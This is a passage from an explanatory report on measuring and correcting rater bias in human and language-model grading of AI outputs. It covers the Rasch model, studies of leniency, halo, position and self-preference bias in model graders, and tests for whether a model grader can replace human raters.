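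The developer can solve this problem by taking μ and σ from each rater's scores on the anchors instead of from the rater's whole workload. If both raters average 3.5 on the anchors with a standard deviation of 1, A's workload averages +0.9 and B's −0.3, which restores the gap. Knowles and Lo recommend this use of shared items. WMT's organisers had sometimes standardised scores within each batch of 100 to 200 sentences, so the same raw score from one person could become a higher or lower standardised score depending on the rest of the batch. In the worst cases, the rank correlation between a rater's raw and standardised scores fell to 0.76.

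*On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) used simulations to show that one very good or very bad system can change the ranking of the others. A terrible system would lower the mean and widen the spread of scores for raters who see a lot of it. Their standardized scores for the remaining systems would then be higher and closer together than other raters' scores.

Riley and colleagues only weakly recommend z-scores. The gains were largest in simulated studies that ignored their other advice, for example by giving some raters far more work than others. Even those studies assigned translations to raters at random, so the result doesn't support standardising when all of a contractor's ratings are for a single model.

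Standardising also leaves some differences between raters in place, because it changes only the mean and spread of their scores. A rater who gives mostly very high and very low scores will still do so afterwards. On the shared English–Japanese sentences, the median rank correlation between two raters was 0.25, and rescaling can't resolve that disagreement because it doesn't change which translations each rater thinks are better.

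### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model estimates the quality of outputs and the severity of raters together, so it doesn't require every rater to receive the same mixture. Its equation is

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k.

P_k is the probability that a rater gives an output the score k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the score just below. The other terms are:

- θ (theta) is the quality of the output.
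- δ (delta) is the difficulty of the criterion. If raters seldom give high marks for accuracy, accuracy has a high δ.
- ρ (rho) is the severity of the rater. Lenient raters have negative values.
- τ_k (tau) is the threshold for score k, the added difficulty of moving up from k − 1 to k.

All four terms are in logits, the natural logarithm of odds. For example, an output has a quality of 1 on a criterion with a difficulty of 0, and the five-point scale has thresholds of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. For a severe rater with a ρ of 1, the right-hand side for the step from 3 to 4 is 1 − 0 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the odds of a 4 against a 3 are e^(−0.5), or 0.61. For a lenient rater with a ρ of −1, the right-hand side is 1.5 and the odds are 4.5.

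The probability of each score is its weight divided by the total of all the weights. The lowest score has a weight of 1, and each higher score's weight is the previous weight multiplied by the odds at that step. For the severe rater, the weights are 1, 4.48, 7.39, 4.48 and 1.

| Score | Severe rater (ρ = 1) | Average rater (ρ = 0) | Lenient rater (ρ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
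| 2 | 24% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 40% | 26% | 8% |
| 4 | 24% | 42% | 35% |
| 5 | 5% | 26% | 57% |
| Expected score | 3.00 | 3.87 | 4.48 |

The same output therefore has an expected score of 3.00 or 4.48, depending on who rates it. Once the model has estimated θ, the developer can report 3.87, the score expected from an average rater.

The size of the correction depends on the output. For an excellent answer with a θ of 4, the severe rater's expected score is 4.79, close to the lenient rater's 4.97 because neither can go above 5. A constant shift of 1.5 points would be right for the first answer but far too large for this one.

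The estimates rely on raters scoring some of the same outputs. If two raters score the same 50 outputs and one is consistently lower, the model attributes the gap to severity and can then apply that estimate to outputs only one of them has scored. Not every version can detect central tendency, the overuse of the middle of the scale. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits the model separately to human and AI raters but uses the same thresholds for everyone in a group, so it can't identify one person who overuses the middle. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give each rater separate thresholds.

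### The OpenAI summaries, reanalysed

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied this version to the news summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' study. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, each on a seven-point scale. The sources were human writers, a method that copied the article's first three sentences, and 17 language models of different sizes and training.

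Agreement was poor to moderate, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.31 for coherence, 0.47 for overall quality, 0.48 for coverage and 0.50 for accuracy. The rubric may have contributed to the large number of 7s. For most criteria, it described only scores of 1, 4 and 7. It also capped accuracy at 5 for any summary that contained something not in the article, so a 6 had almost no meaning.

Most raters had a severity near zero. Raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient, while Raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe. Rater 10 was the furthest from the others and also showed signs of central tendency. The three severe raters were the only ones whose scores did not cluster at 7. They may have been too harsh, or the only ones who looked hard for faults, and the ratings alone can't show which.

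Adjusting for the raters changed the ranking. Among the language models, the 11-billion-parameter T5 had the highest average score, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries and then OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback. A related statistical model without rater terms moved the OpenAI model up to second. When rater terms were included, the OpenAI model and a smaller one also trained with human feedback ranked above all the others and above the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that the raters who scored the larger human-feedback model were severe, and that one of them, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale. They warn that a developer who relies on raw averages might choose the wrong system.

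The evidence for the new ranking is weaker than the evidence that raters differ in severity. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried to analyze all the systems together but could not estimate that model, so they fitted the model to each system separately. Each fit measures severity relative to the people who rated that system. If only severe raters had scored one system and only lenient raters another, each fit would treat its own raters as average, and the adjusted scores would still be unfair to the first system. The paper does not describe putting the 19 sets of estimates on a common scale, so some of the changes in rank could come from different zero points.

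The raters also had few summaries in common. Only 371 summaries had scores from two or more people, an average of about 20 for each separate fit, and a fit compared as many as 15 raters. The paper argues that raters were also linked because they scored different summaries of the same articles, and most of them judged all 19 summaries of each article they took. But if every rater had done this, severity would have affected every system about equally, and correcting for it should hardly have changed the order of the systems. The totals suggest that coverage was less complete, since 6,312 ratings of 639 articles is only about ten per article.

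Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept. They note that four criteria are few for such a model and that some raters' estimates rest on small samples, and they want a larger sample with more criteria. In their checks, the four criteria mostly measured one underlying quality, as the model assumes. A halo effect would produce the same pattern. The choice of criteria could also contribute to it, because one of the four was overall quality, which the rubric allowed raters to base on the other three. Their analysis is good evidence that the way a model accounts for raters can change a ranking, but it doesn't establish that the human-feedback models wrote the best summaries.

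### Reading central tendency from the thresholds

The paper gives two conflicting accounts of how central tendency affects a rater's thresholds. It first says that raters who avoid the ends of the scale have thresholds close together. It then identifies Rater 10 as showing central tendency because the standard deviation of that rater's thresholds is large, meaning that they are far apart.

The equation supports the second account. Mignemi and colleagues define a threshold as the level of quality at which a rater is equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring scores. If the thresholds are far apart, an output has to be extremely good to earn a 5 and extremely bad to earn a 1, so the middle scores cover most outputs. The table shows this for an output in the middle, where θ − δ − ρ is zero.

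| Thresholds | Chance of a 3 | Chance of a 1 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.75, −0.25, 0.25, 0.75 | 30% | 22% |
| −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 40% | 11% |
| −3, −1, 1, 3 | 56% | 2% |
| 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | 5% | 77% |

The last row has the same standard deviation as the second, but its thresholds are in reverse order and the rater almost always picks an end of the scale, so standard deviation alone can't identify central tendency. The analyst also needs to check that the thresholds rise in order, which *Rating the Raters* does to judge whether the response scale is working properly. If a rater seldom uses some scores, the thresholds will also be poorly estimated and can lie far apart by chance.

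Central tendency and severity are easy to confuse when most outputs are good, because both lead raters to score good outputs too low. Scores on weak outputs distinguish the two, since a severe rater will score these lower than colleagues do, while a rater with central tendency will score them higher.

### Where the correction fails

The Rasch model cannot detect leniency that all raters share. If the analyst adds 1 to every output's quality and 1 to every rater's severity, θ − ρ stays the same and the model predicts the same scores. The analyst therefore has to choose a zero point, usually by setting the average severity to zero. If every rater is one point too generous, the adjusted scores will be one point too high, though the comparison between outputs will be fair. Anchors with trustworthy outside scores can set the zero point, and shared leniency then appears as negative severity.

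If two groups of raters have no outputs in common, a statistical model cannot separate a difference in leniency from a difference in the quality of the outputs they rated. A few shared outputs make an estimate possible but not reliable. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the estimated gap between two raters who share four outputs has a standard error of 0.7 points. With 50 shared outputs, it is 0.2. A correction based on four shared outputs could easily add more error than the bias it is meant to remove. Errors also accumulate when raters are linked only through other raters. If A shares 50 outputs with B, B shares 50 with C, and C shares 50 with D, the estimated gap between A and D has a standard error of about 0.35 points.

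Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging the most extreme 5% of raters on each measure for review. That is less than one person in a pool of 15, but 50 people in a pool of 1,000, even if every rater in the larger pool is excellent. Combining the rule with anchors would show whether a flagged rater is wrong or only unusual.

The standard model also assumes that each rater is equally severe with every output and that all raters are equally consistent. Suppose half of a rater's work is medical, and the rater is two points too harsh on it but accurate on everything else. The model will estimate the rater's severity at about one point, so after the correction the medical answers are still a point too low and the others are a point too high. Favouritism towards one model also breaks the assumption of equal severity, and hiding the models' names is a better remedy than a severity term. Mignemi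 and colleagues let severity vary with the individual output and consistency vary between raters, but each added term needs more overlapping ratings to estimate. *Rating the Raters* describes how analysts in the Rasch tradition keep the model when the data fit it poorly, and treat the poor fit as information about the raters, the criteria or the quality they are trying to measure.

Such a misfit may come from a difference in values. The psychiatrist who marked down chatbots for not saying they were AI would count as severe on the boundaries scale in the Rasch model, and the correction would raise those scores towards the other psychiatrists' scores. Knowles and Lo raise the same concern about choosing raters who agree with each other, which could exclude speakers of a dialect in which a translation is wrong. Before correcting an unusual rater's scores, the developer should ask the rater to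 explain a few of them. If the rater has misread the scale, a correction or more training is appropriate. If the rater objects to something the others accept, the developer has to decide whose standard the product should meet, and should report the uncorrected scores beside the corrected ones.

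## How model graders score, compared with people

Researchers can test a model grader for leniency, central tendency, halo and favouritism with much the same methods they use on people. The tests are easier to run on a model because it can score every output several times at little cost. So far, researchers have found most of the familiar human biases in model graders, though not always in the same direction or to the same degree, and some problems that people don't have.

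### From prompt to score

A model grader's prompt usually contains the rubric, the scale, the output to be judged and instructions on the form of the reply. In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a short prompt for rating translations. They gave the model the lowest and highest possible scores, told it to consider fluency and accuracy of meaning, and asked for a number with no explanation. They then supplied the original sentence and its translation, and ended the prompt with "Score:" so the natural continuation was a number.

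The model gives every possible continuation a probability. Suppose the probabilities are 20% for a score of 3, 50% for a 4 and 30% for a 5. A setting called temperature controls how the software chooses among them. At a temperature of 0 it always takes the most likely score, 4. At a temperature of 1 it draws at random in those proportions, so the same output sometimes gets a 3 or a 5. The developer can repeat the call and average the draws, or calculate the average directly from the probabilities (4.1 in this example). Sato and colleagues drew ten scores for each translation, discarded replies that weren't numbers, moved any score outside the scale to its nearest end, and averaged the rest. Averaging reduces the randomness of the draws but, as with human raters, doesn't remove a consistent bias.

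If the rubric has several criteria, the developer can ask for all the scores in one reply or make a separate call for each. In a single reply, each score becomes part of the text the model is continuing, so an early high score can influence the later ones and produce a halo effect. If the developer also grades each output in a separate call, the grader starts from the same prompt every time, so it can't tire and one output can't affect the next one's score. The grader can still change if the company that hosts it replaces the model.

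### GPT-5-mini as a supervisor

Rilke and Sliwka tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini in three studies, each with a clearer standard of performance than the one before. In the first, it rated how well the chief executives of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, performed in 2024. The prompt contained only each executive's name and company. The model rated about 60% of them "Meets Expectations", the midpoint of a scale from "Unsatisfactory" to "Outstanding".

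The researchers then told the model to give a 1 to the worst fifth of the executives, a 2 to the next fifth, and so on. It gave a 1 to 0.2% of them and a 2 to 3.4%. The average rating was about 3.6, whereas a correct division into fifths would average 3. When the model rated five executives in one prompt, the scores were more spread out, but the average rose further and still only 0.8% got a 1.

Some clustering of ratings is sensible when a rater knows little about the person. But lack of information would make high ratings as rare as low ones, so it doesn't explain the leniency. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model learned to be lenient from its training text, in which people seldom write harshly about business leaders, but they didn't test this explanation.

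In the second study, GPT-5-mini wrote job applications for three entry-level positions, with instructions specifying which fifth each should fall into by quality. A separate instance of the model, which didn't see those instructions, rated them. When it rated applications one at a time on the ordinary scale, its scores were off by about 0.75 points on average, largely because weak applications scored too high. Those meant to deserve a 1 mostly got a 2 or a 3. When it rated five at a time, the average error fell to about 0.5 points and the scores became less lenient. When it rated them in groups of five and was also told to divide the applications into fifths, it gave each score to roughly 20% of them.

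Comparison therefore helped the model as it helps people. But "accuracy" here means agreement with an instruction given to the same model, and no person checked whether the supposedly bad applications were actually bad. The random groups also contained a mix of all five levels, while a developer's outputs may all be good.

The third study reused the typing experiment in which a bonus for the worker had raised people's ratings by 9.7 points. GPT-5-mini got the same information as the human supervisors, including the worker's result on one page out of ten and the average and spread of all workers' results. Telling it that its rating would set the worker's bonus changed its ratings by less than 0.1 points.

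The model's ratings also reflected the evidence better than most people's did. If a worker typed 3 of the 10 images on the page correctly, the model's rating was about 36. That is a little over halfway from the overall average of 42.5 to the page's score of 30, and close to the best estimate anyone can make from a single page. After adjustment for how typical each page was, the model's error was 8.9 points smaller than people's without a bonus and 12.6 points smaller with one.

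This success depended on both an objective signal, the number of correct images, and a known distribution to compare it with. Even then, the model gave 56.5% of workers the midpoint of the scale from "Unsatisfactory" to "Outstanding", because the prompt didn't define an outstanding result. The clustering and the leniency disappeared only when the model had to divide workers into fifths. A consoling reply has no count of correct items or known distribution of quality, so a grader's scores for it may look more like the ratings of the chief executives. The bonus test also covers only sympathy for a stranger, so it doesn't show that a grader would treat its own developer's model like any other.

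### Twelve graders and 2,377 essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports how 12 models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen marked student essays. The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and marking essays differs from judging chatbot answers, so its numbers shouldn't be applied directly to chatbot ratings. But its design is unusually strong because every grader scored nearly every essay three times, and Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses before collecting the data.

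The main set contained 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, each marked out of 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human marks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. The other ten models all gave lower marks than the people did.

All 12 graders had similar correlations with the human marks, between .47 and .56. The correlation was .50 for Llama 3.3 70B and .53 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If each model's offset from the human marks applied evenly, an essay that people gave 700 would get 730 from Llama and 511 from Claude. A developer who compared only their correlations would not see this difference.

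The other 1,400 essays were in English, and two trained people had marked each one. Their averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the eleven model graders' averages spread over 15–33% of it. Eleven graders are bound to cover a wider range than two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much. But the two people had been trained to a common standard, while the models had only a prompt, so untrained people might differ much more than this pair did.

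Having the same grader score an essay repeatedly made little difference. According to Sunkavalli's variance estimates, a single score from a randomly chosen grader typically lies about 98 points from the panel's average for that essay. Averaging three scores from the same grader reduces this to about 92 points, and further repeats cannot reduce it below 88. Those 88 points come from the grader's overall severity and its consistent differences from the panel on particular essays.

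New versions of a model often scored the same essays quite differently:

| Change of version | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, and they did not all go in the same direction. A developer that upgraded its grader from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 might conclude that its product had become much worse. Sunkavalli reached all the models through one hosting platform, so changes in the platform's software may have contributed to the shifts. The platform also withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, so that model has no scores for the English essays.

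Correcting for severity did not clearly change which grader agreed best with people, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction. The largest reversal was .029 on the kappa scale, well within the .107 that chance could produce, but the test could have missed smaller real reversals. Agreement with people clearly moved in four of the five cases where a grader was replaced by a new version. The prediction had been that new versions would change in severity but not in agreement, so that the usual checks would miss the change. The graders also failed to match trained people in accuracy, as the best grader's error was smaller than the typical gap between two trained raters on only one of the four sets of English essays.

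In the first comparison, model graders appeared to show stronger halo effects than trained people, but the two groups had scored different essays on different criteria. When both scored the same essays on the same criteria, no model grader showed a stronger halo effect than the worse of the two human raters. Sunkavalli ran this check only after seeing the first result, and considers the question unresolved.

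### What the remedies achieved

After the main study, Sunkavalli tested several corrections. Subtracting each grader's average offset, estimated from anchor essays with human marks, reduced the typical error from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors and 160 with 100. A straight-line correction, which can also stretch or compress the scale, reduced it to 154. A more flexible correction, which matched the whole distribution of scores, only reduced it to 178 because it fitted quirks of the small anchor set.

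Even after correction, a grader can still make many wrong pass/fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After correction with 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. Correction therefore reduced wrong decisions from more than half of the essays to about a quarter, but Sunkavalli considers none of the corrected graders fit to make such decisions alone.

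Anchors worked better when the model version changed. Correcting Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 separately removed the false 133-point drop and left a typical error of about 7 points in the comparison. A developer can detect a shift in scoring between versions by having both score the same essays. Twenty essays gave at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts, while the 19-point shift required about 100.

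Scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the measured halo effect, from .31 to .16. This helps a developer tell whether a model is weak on accuracy or on tone, but it multiplies the number of calls.

Corrections apply only to the conditions in which the developer measured them. Replacing the five ENEM criteria with a single overall score changed some graders' severity by almost 0.8 standard deviations of the human marks. Rewording the English instructions changed which graders were most severe. Graders may also need separate corrections for strong and weak outputs, because they were harsher on strong essays in two of the four English sets and harsher on weak essays in another. The limit on reply length prevented graders from writing out their reasons before scoring, and doing so might have changed the results.

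### Lenient on one task, severe on another

Model graders that score work too low on one task can miss obvious faults on another. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a 2025 test by a group at the National University of Singapore. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then judged whether one another's feedback was valid. They accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

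Suppose 10% of the feedback is invalid, and a grader accepts 96% of the valid feedback and catches 25% of the invalid. It would miss three-quarters of the invalid feedback but still agree with the human verdict in 89% of cases and report an invalid rate of 6.1%, both of which look respectable. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but rejected about a sixth of the valid feedback.

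The largest error in the resulting estimates was 17.6 percentage points. A majority vote among the graders reduced it only to 14.8 points, because most of them missed the same faults. Treating feedback as invalid if at least four of the 14 graders objected reduced it to 2.8 points, though that threshold may not suit other tasks. AICET reduced it the most, to 1.2 points, by estimating each grader's two error rates from human labels, which took people about 200 hours to produce.

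A few words in the prompt can also change how severely a model grades. In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) had six fairly small models mark Korean essays that people had given an average of 3.49 out of 5. The models averaged 3.35 with neutral instructions and 2.73 when told to act as a strict judge. When a strict and a lenient version exchanged their scores and reasons over several rounds, the final average was 2.90, so the lenient version didn't cancel out the strict one. The scores from the debate also ranked the essays less accurately than those from a single neutral grader. A developer who tells a grader to be strict in order to counter leniency should therefore check its scores against human ones.

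In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol compared nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, with people who had answered ten questions about the hatefulness of social media comments. All nine models were more likely than the median person to rate a comment as hateful. In a wider group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to do this less, with a correlation of 0.52.

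How the models differed from people also depended on the question. The models were especially ready to call a comment hate speech overall, but less ready than expected to find that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol examined the largest disagreements and concluded that the models took the questions about severe content more literally. Subtracting one average offset per model would not correct both tendencies, or the differences between target groups. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than expected, while most did so less readily for comments about gay people.

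Parts of the five-point scale also worked poorly for the models. On the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the Rasch thresholds were out of order, so some intermediate answers were never the most likely choice, however hateful the comment. The models' ratings for violence still agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, so an agreement check would not have revealed the problem. People had also struggled with the genocide scale, and the dataset's creators had already reduced it to two answers.

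### Where people and graders each disagree

Model graders that rank outputs roughly as people do may still have trouble with different cases. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* compares eight people with 17 small open models that rated 1,600 news summaries. The two groups' estimates of quality had a correlation of only 0.37. The rank correlation between the three human experts and the seven larger models was much higher, at 0.69.

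The researchers then measured how far the actual ratings were from the Rasch model's predictions. They counted a rating task as hard for a group if this gap was larger than the group's median gap. On factual consistency, 75% of the tasks were hard for the model graders and 51% were hard for people. On coherence, or how well the parts of a summary fit together, 35% were hard for the model graders and 57% were hard for people.

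The models' ratings were therefore least predictable where they had to check a summary against its source. Their scores for coherence were steadier but may not be more accurate, because all 17 models could make the same mistake. The largest model had 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a language model), so much larger models might handle the factual checks better.

### Overused numbers

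Model graders can also favour a particular score. Sato and colleagues compared four small models before and after alignment, the additional training that teaches a model to follow instructions. When the models scored translations from 0 to 9, their scores were fairly spread out before alignment but clustered around 8 afterwards. This happened for several language pairs, even though the human scores for those pairs had quite different distributions. With such a grader, a translation system could pass a threshold of 7 without being good.

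In the worst case, Gemma's scores for English–German translations clustered so tightly after alignment that their correlation with human scores fell from 0.33 to 0.08. The other three models' scores also clustered, but their correlations for that language pair improved slightly. In general, tighter clustering went with less accurate scores, although aligned models still tended to be better graders than raw ones.

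Changing the range of scores in the prompt worked best of the remedies that Sato and colleagues tried, but they found no rule for choosing the range. Their models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and are now old. GPT-5-mini's tendency to give the midpoint score suggests that a newer model can still overuse a score, though not necessarily the same one as the older models.

### Order and length

In pairwise comparisons, some graders choose an answer because of its position. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four open models judge pairs of answers in both orders. The models picked the answer shown first 78% of the time. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs overall, and in 78.8% for Gemma 2. A grader choosing at random would reverse itself half the time, so a higher rate means position was systematically affecting the choice.

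The usual remedy for position bias is to grade each pair in both orders and count it as a tie if the verdict reverses. This stops position from favouring either model, but it also discards any real preference the grader had in those pairs. At a reversal rate of 55.4%, more than half the pairs become ties.

These graders date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Sachdeva and Boudol tested a related effect in newer models by reversing the order of their ten questions, so that the one on genocide came first. Most of the nine models then became less inclined to rate text as hateful, but the change was statistically significant only for the four least capable. This suggests that stronger models may be less sensitive to order, although question order may not have the same effect as the order of competing answers.

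*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that model graders' ratings of how verbose a response was had a correlation of .87 with its length, compared with .44 for people's ratings. This doesn't mean that the graders preferred long answers. People may call a long answer concise if it needs all its words, so a developer who uses a grader to penalise padding might also penalise useful detail.

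### Separating self-preference from quality

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to score its own outputs higher than they deserve. Studies in 2024 reported it in several models, but the earliest studies didn't separate bias from real quality. For example, if a model writes the better answer in 70% of comparisons and chooses its own answer in 70%, all its choices may be correct.

Later studies used questions with known answers and looked at cases where the grader's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. Choosing its own answer is then a mistake, but self-preference may not be the cause. A model that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to judge solutions to it, and would then sometimes choose its own wrong answer by chance.

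Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. They replaced the grader's inferior answer with an equally inferior answer to the same question from another model, then measured how much more often the grader had voted for its own:

self-preference = vote for its own inferior answer − vote for another model's inferior answer.

On one set of general requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average vote of 39.1% and other models' inferior answers about 32.3%, a self-preference of 6.8 points. But on a reading test, it favoured other models' wrong answers over its own by 7.6 points.

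When Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier sets of experiments with this control, only about half of the results remained statistically significant. The paper also gives a figure of 89.6%, but the abstract and introduction describe it differently, so it isn't a reliable measure of how much of the bias was real. Some self-preference remained, and on the general requests it rose from roughly zero in the smallest Qwen 2.5 models to 11.9 points in the 32-billion-parameter model. If larger models recognise or favour their own style more, the problem could be worse in current graders, but results from one model family on one dataset aren't enough to establish that.

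A label showing who made an output has its own effect on a model grader's score. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having graders judge selections in a task with no right answer, which removed differences in writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the graders didn't know who had made a selection. Labelling a selection as the grader's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whoever had really made it. Hiding the source is therefore a simple protection, with the same limits as for human raters.

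A grader can also favour models from its own family. Awuni and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, and no grader judged its own answers. Comparing a grader's support for its own family with its support for the others mostly reflected the quality of the answers. Qwen looked strongly biased by this measure, at 16 points, and Yi looked unbiased, but Qwen's answers were the best in the study and Yi's were the worst.

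The better test keeps the answers the same and changes the grader. The table shows the share of comparisons each family's answers won, with ties counted as half:

| Family that wrote the answers | Grader from the same family | Average of the other three graders | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
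| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

The small mismatch in the Llama row is due to rounding. All four families scored higher with a related grader, by an average of 6.7 points. If two models were tied under outside graders, a gain of that size would give one of them a win rate of nearly 57%. A developer that uses one of its older models to compare its new model with a rival's could mistake this gain for progress.

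The lift remained when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human preferences on a subset of answers, although their two human raters agreed on only two-thirds of the items. Familiarity may explain part of the lift. Words in same-family answers were about twice as predictable to the grader as words in other answers, and accounting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This association doesn't prove that familiarity caused the votes. The models tested were from 2024, so the size of the lift may differ in newer families.

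### The biases side by side

The human and model results in this table mostly come from different tasks, so the sizes are directly comparable only for the halo effect and the bonus.

| Bias | Human raters | Model graders |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency and severity | Frederiksen, Lange and Kriechel found that supervisors gave the lowest two of five grades in at most 4.2% of cases. | Sunkavalli found average essay marks from 30 points above the human ones to 189 below. AICET found that graders missed more than three-quarters of invalid feedback. |
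| Central tendency and overused scores | In the same firms' records, 81% of white-collar ratings at Fokker were at the midpoint. | Rilke and Sliwka found about 60% of chief executives at the midpoint. Sato and colleagues found scores clustered around 8 on a scale from 0 to 9. |
| Halo effect | On two sets of English essays, Sunkavalli measured .36 to .59 in trained raters. | On the same essays, Sunkavalli measured .07 to .58 in graders. |
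| Sympathy for the person rated | Kusterer and Sliwka found that a bonus for the worker raised ratings by 9.7 points. | Rilke and Sliwka found no effect of the same bonus on GPT-5-mini. |
| Favouritism by label | Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues found a preference for text labelled "human", even when the label was false. | Chae and colleagues found higher scores for selections labelled as the grader's own and lower ones for those labelled as another's. |
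| Favouritism through a close connection | Breuer and colleagues found better ratings in smaller teams for the same recorded performance. | Awuni and colleagues found a lift of 3.4 to 8.4 points for answers from the grader's own family. |
| Order | *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports that people often contradicted one another when the order of difficult answers changed. | Awuni and colleagues found that swapping the answers reversed 55.4% of verdicts. |
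| Length | Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang found that length influenced votes more than any other feature of style they tested. | *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reports that verbosity ratings followed length more closely than people's did, which is not evidence of a preference for length. |
| Change over time | Levari and colleagues found that people widened their idea of a threat when threats became rare. | Sunkavalli found shifts of 19 to 133 points out of 1,000 between versions of a model. |

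## When model scores can stand in for human ratings

A grader can have several of the biases in the table above and still replace a human rater if its scores lead the developer to the same decisions. To check this, the developer needs to have people and the grader score the same outputs.

### What the developer has to show

The standard for a model grader is how often people agree with each other. A grader that matches a doctor's verdict 75% of the time is doing badly if two doctors agree 95% of the time, but it could hardly do better if they agree 76% of the time.

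A grader that agrees closely with human raters can still produce the wrong release decision. Suppose release requires 95% of outputs to be acceptable, and the model's true share is 93%. A grader that accepts everything agrees with a perfect human rater on 93% of the outputs, yet it passes a model that should fail. The developer therefore needs to know separately how often the grader accepts good outputs and how often it rejects bad ones. Repeating past release decisions with the grader's scores also helps, including some where the model failed.

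The grader then has to stay reliable as both it and the outputs it rates change. A new version of a grader can be much more severe or lenient than the old one, and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) predicted that absolute scores would shift more than pairwise results when the grader changes. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests graders separately on answers from newer models, answers from older models and unfamiliar questions. A grader that rates short medical answers well may be poor at rating long research reports.

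The human ratings are often the hardest part of the check to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), a study of how language models handle executives' decisions, points out that an organisation loses access to its original experts over time, and that a new group would give different numbers. New experts can rescore some of the old outputs, as testing companies' new panels do, but the developer has to keep those outputs and budget for the work.

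The reference scores also have to come from people. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), only 15 of 54 test cases on code quality had scores from human experts. A model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39, so the reported agreement mostly measures how well a grader matches another model. The paper discloses this weakness, but the agreement figure alone doesn't show it.

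### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a yes-or-no test for whether a model grader can stand in for human raters. The grader passes if it represents the group of raters at least as well as one of the raters does, after an allowance for the grader's lower cost. The test needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 outputs.

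Suppose Anna, Ben, Chloe and the grader have each scored the same 100 answers. The developer starts with Anna, checking for each answer whether her score or the grader's is closer to Ben's and Chloe's. The grader is closer on 20 answers, Anna is closer on 25, and they tie on 55. Ties count for both, so the grader does at least as well as Anna on 75% of the answers, and Anna does at least as well as the grader on 80%.

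Anna leads by five percentage points, but her time costs more. Calderon and colleagues therefore give the grader a head start, ε (epsilon), which they set at 0.1 against crowdworkers, 0.15 against skilled raters and 0.2 against experts. A t-test then checks whether Anna's lead is reliably smaller than ε:

t = (average lead − ε) / (s / √n).

Here s is the standard deviation of the individual results, each counted as +1 when Anna is closer, −1 when the grader is closer and 0 for a tie. In the example, s is 0.67 and n is 100. If Anna is an expert, t is (0.05 − 0.20) / 0.067, or about −2.2. If her true lead were 0.2, a t that low would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so this is evidence that the grader is good enough to replace her. If she is a crowdworker, t is only −0.7 and the evidence is too weak.

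The developer repeats the comparison for Ben and Chloe, correcting for multiple tests. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

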